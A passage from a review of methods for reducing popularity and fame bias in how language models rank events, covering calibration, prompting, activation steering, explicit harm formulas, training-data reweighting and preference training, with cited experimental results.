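| None of the above | 14.5% | 25.9% | 11.4 | Yes |
| Baseline | 42.5% | 49.6% | 7.2 | No |
| Reverse control | 43.3% | 45.8% | 2.5 | No (it is meant to be the most famous) |

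The biggest gain for any single model, 54.1 points, came in the popular trap, where a program with no knowledge of the facts could score 100% by always choosing the least famous option. Falcon-7B's results on the EntityQuestions set suggest that PopDebias works partly by favoring less famous options. Falcon-7B's score in the trap rose from 27.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, to 81.4%, and knowledge of the facts can't explain most of those correct answers.

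The baseline and the reverse control are fairer tests, with average gains of 7.2 and 2.5 points. Even the baseline rewards avoiding famous answers, because more than half of the right answers in EntityQuestions have a fame score below 0.1, while the researchers asked GPT-4o to make most of the wrong answers well known or moderately known. Falcon-7B chose one of the two most famous options in 50.6% of baseline questions, as a model with no preference for fame would, but its accuracy still rose from 26.7% to 39.2%.

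The small gain in the reverse control counts in the method's favor, because always avoiding famous answers would do very badly there. But if the calibration questions come from the same version as the test questions, the regression can learn whether fame is misleading in that version. The method would not have that information when a user asks an ordinary question. A stricter test would calibrate on a separate set of questions and use test questions whose right answer is equally likely to fall anywhere from the least to the most famous option.

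PopDebias hasn't been tested on questions about importance. To use it for them, a developer would have to calibrate it on cases with a known answer, such as disasters with reliable death tolls, and then apply the correction to the rest. The correction would also depend on the measure chosen, so one calibrated on deaths could be wrong for displacement.

### Telling or steering a model to ignore fame

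Telling a model to ignore fame is simpler but has little effect. When Abdallah and colleagues warned four models that popular options might be wrong, accuracy in the popular trap changed by −4.2 to +2.8 points.

Requests for variety have a similar weakness. *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a model's film recommendations, counting the most watched fifth of films as popular. When asked for a diverse list, the model mostly replaced popular films with other popular films from different genres, and its recommendations became less accurate. Asking it to apply "popularity debiasing" slightly increased the number of niche films, but not enough for users who prefer them. The researchers had more success when they added data to the prompt about which films were popular and how much each user liked popular films, which they report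 improved both accuracy and fairness. Models may respond better to information about popularity than to an instruction to avoid it, although viewing counts for films are easier to supply than data on how much exposure every event in a year received.

Another approach is to change the model's internal activations. Huang and colleagues found directions in two models' activations that corresponded to four families of cognitive bias, and reduced biased answers by 26 to 32% by shifting the activations along them. One family is called "information processing and salience", but its test measured whether the order of two options affects a model's choice, so the result provides little evidence about exposure. Correcting judgment biases in Qwen also lowered its performance on other tasks by up to 19 percentage points. A more relevant experiment would shift the familiarity signal that Brzezinka found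 and check whether the model's ranking of events changes. That signal also helps a model decline to answer when it lacks the facts, so suppressing it might lead to more invented facts.

### Ranking by a stated criterion

Instead of correcting a vague judgment, a user can replace it with a calculation. The user states a criterion, has the model estimate the quantities it depends on, and only then asks for a ranking. For harm to survivors, one simple criterion is

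$$H = N \times s \times t,$$

where $N$ is the number of people affected, $s$ is the average severity on a scale from 0 to 1, and $t$ is the duration in years. If event A was a drought that affected 2 million people at a severity of 0.1 for a year, $H$ is 200,000. If event B was an eruption that affected 50,000 people at a severity of 0.2 for six months, $H$ is 5,000. Deaths could enter the same total as years of life lost.

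The formula shows how accurate the estimates need to be. If each of the three estimates is typically too high or too low by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the ratio of two events' scores is typically wrong by a factor of about 15 ($3^{\sqrt{6}}$). Errors of this size should usually not reverse the fortyfold gap between A and B, but they might reverse a fivefold gap.

Parts of this procedure have some support. Lehmann and colleagues' models ranked rivers and cities more accurately through their numerical estimates than through direct choices, and written reasoning narrowed that gap. In the study of summaries, GPT-4o's explicit importance ratings agreed with experts better than its selections did. Stating criteria isn't enough, though, because o3 undervalued real-world impact even when its prompt listed impact as a criterion of newsworthiness. The full procedure, from estimating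 the number of people affected, severity and duration to ranking a year's events, is still a proposal.

Severity is probably the most fragile of the three estimates. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) had four models rate the severity of events in Chinese news headlines on a five-point scale. Emotional wording combined with an approximate quantity raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points compared with an objective version. The effect was smaller with 29 real manipulative headlines, which raised ratings by 0.19 points for one DeepSeek model and 0.39 for a MiMo model. Giving the models the full article reduced the bias by 54 to 80%. If dramatic events get more emotional coverage, a model's estimate of their severity could bring back the distortion the procedure is meant to avoid.

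Models tend to estimate magnitude less accurately for obscure events, because they recall facts about them less reliably. When a model doesn't reliably recall a death toll, its estimate may shift toward a typical one. Suppose an obscure event killed 10,000 people and a typical toll is 10. If the model's estimate lands halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, it will be about 316 deaths. If the model recalls the tolls of famous events exactly, it will then rank a famous event that killed 1,000 people above the obscure one. The ranking would favor the event with more exposure in the training text, even though each step of the reasoning would look sensible.

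Supplying the figures from a database solves much of this problem. The database should also supply the list of candidates, because if the model lists the events itself, any it omits will never be ranked. Records of disasters have gaps too, especially in poor countries, so missing figures should be marked as missing, not entered as zeros.

Researchers still have to choose how to measure importance. A heat wave that kills 10,000 people ranks above a flood that kills 500 and displaces 5 million if the measure is deaths, but probably below it if the measure is people affected. Ranking events under several measures would show which positions depend on that choice.

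### Changing the training text

The methods above leave the model's parameters unchanged. Developers could instead change how much each document counts in training. The training loss is a sum over documents, so developers can multiply each document's loss by a weight. If each article about an event with $M$ articles has weight $M^{-k}$, the event's total weight is $M^{1-k}$. With $k = 0.5$, B's hundredfold lead over A in coverage becomes a tenfold lead, and with $k = 1$ the two events count equally.

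Weighting by importance is much harder. For A to have 100 times B's total weight, matching the ratio of deaths, each article about A would have to count as much as 10,000 articles about B. This is roughly like showing the model the same 500 articles 10,000 times. *FictionalQA* (2025), reviewing earlier work, notes that repetition reliably makes models memorize text and that too much of it can harm performance. Developers would also have to know which event each document is about and how many people that event killed. If they had that information for every event, they could give it to the model directly.

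Removing duplicates is easier, and the same review reports that it reduces memorization and often improves performance. It would stop a news agency story copied by a thousand websites from counting a thousand times. But it wouldn't affect a thousand separately written articles about the same event, and much of the excess coverage of B might come from such articles.

The experiment by Chan and colleagues is still the best evidence that rebalancing changes more than recall. Their small models relied much less on frequency when the text mentioned countries about equally often. Other results concern only recall. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) selected training text to limit the number of facts and even out their frequencies. A model with 110 million parameters trained on this selection memorized 1.3 times as many Wikipedia facts as one of the same size trained on all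 the text, and as many as a model more than ten times its size trained on all of it. They didn't test whether the smaller model also ranked things differently.

Models sometimes learn facts better when the training text mentions some individuals more often than others. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models start acquiring facts sooner when a few individuals dominate the text, but then learn about rare individuals faster when everyone appears equally often. It suggests changing these frequencies during training. If they stay fixed, the best frequencies are more uneven when there is more to learn or training is shorter.

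Developers can also add text about neglected subjects. They could include more reference works, since *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) notes that Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of the tokens used to train OLMo 2. Generated documents could cover other subjects, but models that Slocum and colleagues trained on such documents brought up their subject where it wasn't relevant, unless the researchers mixed in ordinary text and added a tag to each document that was masked during training. Too much added text about a neglected subject would give it the kind of prominence that overrepresented subjects have now.

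A more radical option is to remove names from the training text. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on text in which software had replaced the names of people, places and events with placeholders. The models could recall almost no facts, but they used supplied documents better than models trained on the original text. With retrieved Wikipedia passages, accuracy on one set of trivia questions rose from 52.8% to 63.4%. Such a model has little chance to learn which events are famous, so it might rank a supplied list with less bias toward them, though Cohen and colleagues didn't test this. The software also missed 10 to 13% of names, and the model couldn't produce a list of major events on its own.

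### Learning from preferences and rankings

Training on preferences can change what a model chooses without changing how often each option appeared in its pretraining text. Parikh (*How Language Models Learn Taste*, 2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and separately to recommend some brands and pick one. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 categories. For running shoes, models most often named Nike but picked Brooks, and for browsers they most often named Chrome but picked Firefox. Models usually recommended the brand they had named, but picked it only 31% of the time.

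To find where this preference arose, Parikh tested three open models at successive stages of training. In all three, the biggest change came with *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. When the models chose from a fixed list, this stage made them 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to prefer the usual pick to the usual name. The training data contained almost no brand comparisons. The preferred answer recommended one of the picked brands in only three of the 260,000 pairs used for one model.

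This is some of the clearest evidence that later training can weaken a model's preference for the most familiar name. It doesn't show that the new choices are better, because the study relied on other language models to judge the answers and had no independent measure of quality. In the one case where a single judge rated all the pairs, training moved the model's picks about 8 points toward that judge's favorites. The method may have replaced a preference for market leaders with a preference for brands that enthusiasts like. It can also overcorrect, as when models named Delta but picked Singapore Airlines, which doesn't fly from Atlanta to Denver.

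Developers could instead train models on rankings that reflect human judgments of importance. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of scientific papers, matching the papers in each pair by field and period, and trained models to predict which one had more citations. The models saw titles, abstracts and dates but no author names. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters improved from 69.7% to 82.7% accuracy, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%, and did about as well on papers published after those in its training pairs. Tong and colleagues describe this as learning to judge potential impact, but citations measure the attention of other scientists, which a paper may receive because its subject is fashionable.

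News rankings have the same limitation, since they record editors' choices, not harm. *NewsHomepages* (Welsh, Kaz and colleagues, 2025) collected 363,340 snapshots of more than 3,000 news sites and trained small models to predict which of two neighboring stories an editor had made more prominent. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 57% to 82% in a sample of outlets. The paper then used the models to rank policies passed in San Francisco by newsworthiness.

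To teach a model to judge harm, developers would need pairs of events labeled by which did more harm, such as which of two epidemics caused a greater loss of years of healthy life. Labels could come from health agencies' estimates for diseases and from disaster databases for floods and earthquakes. The pairs should include many in which the more harmful event got less coverage, or the model could score well by choosing the event with more coverage. The labels for these pairs are also the least certain, because places that get little coverage often have poor records of deaths.
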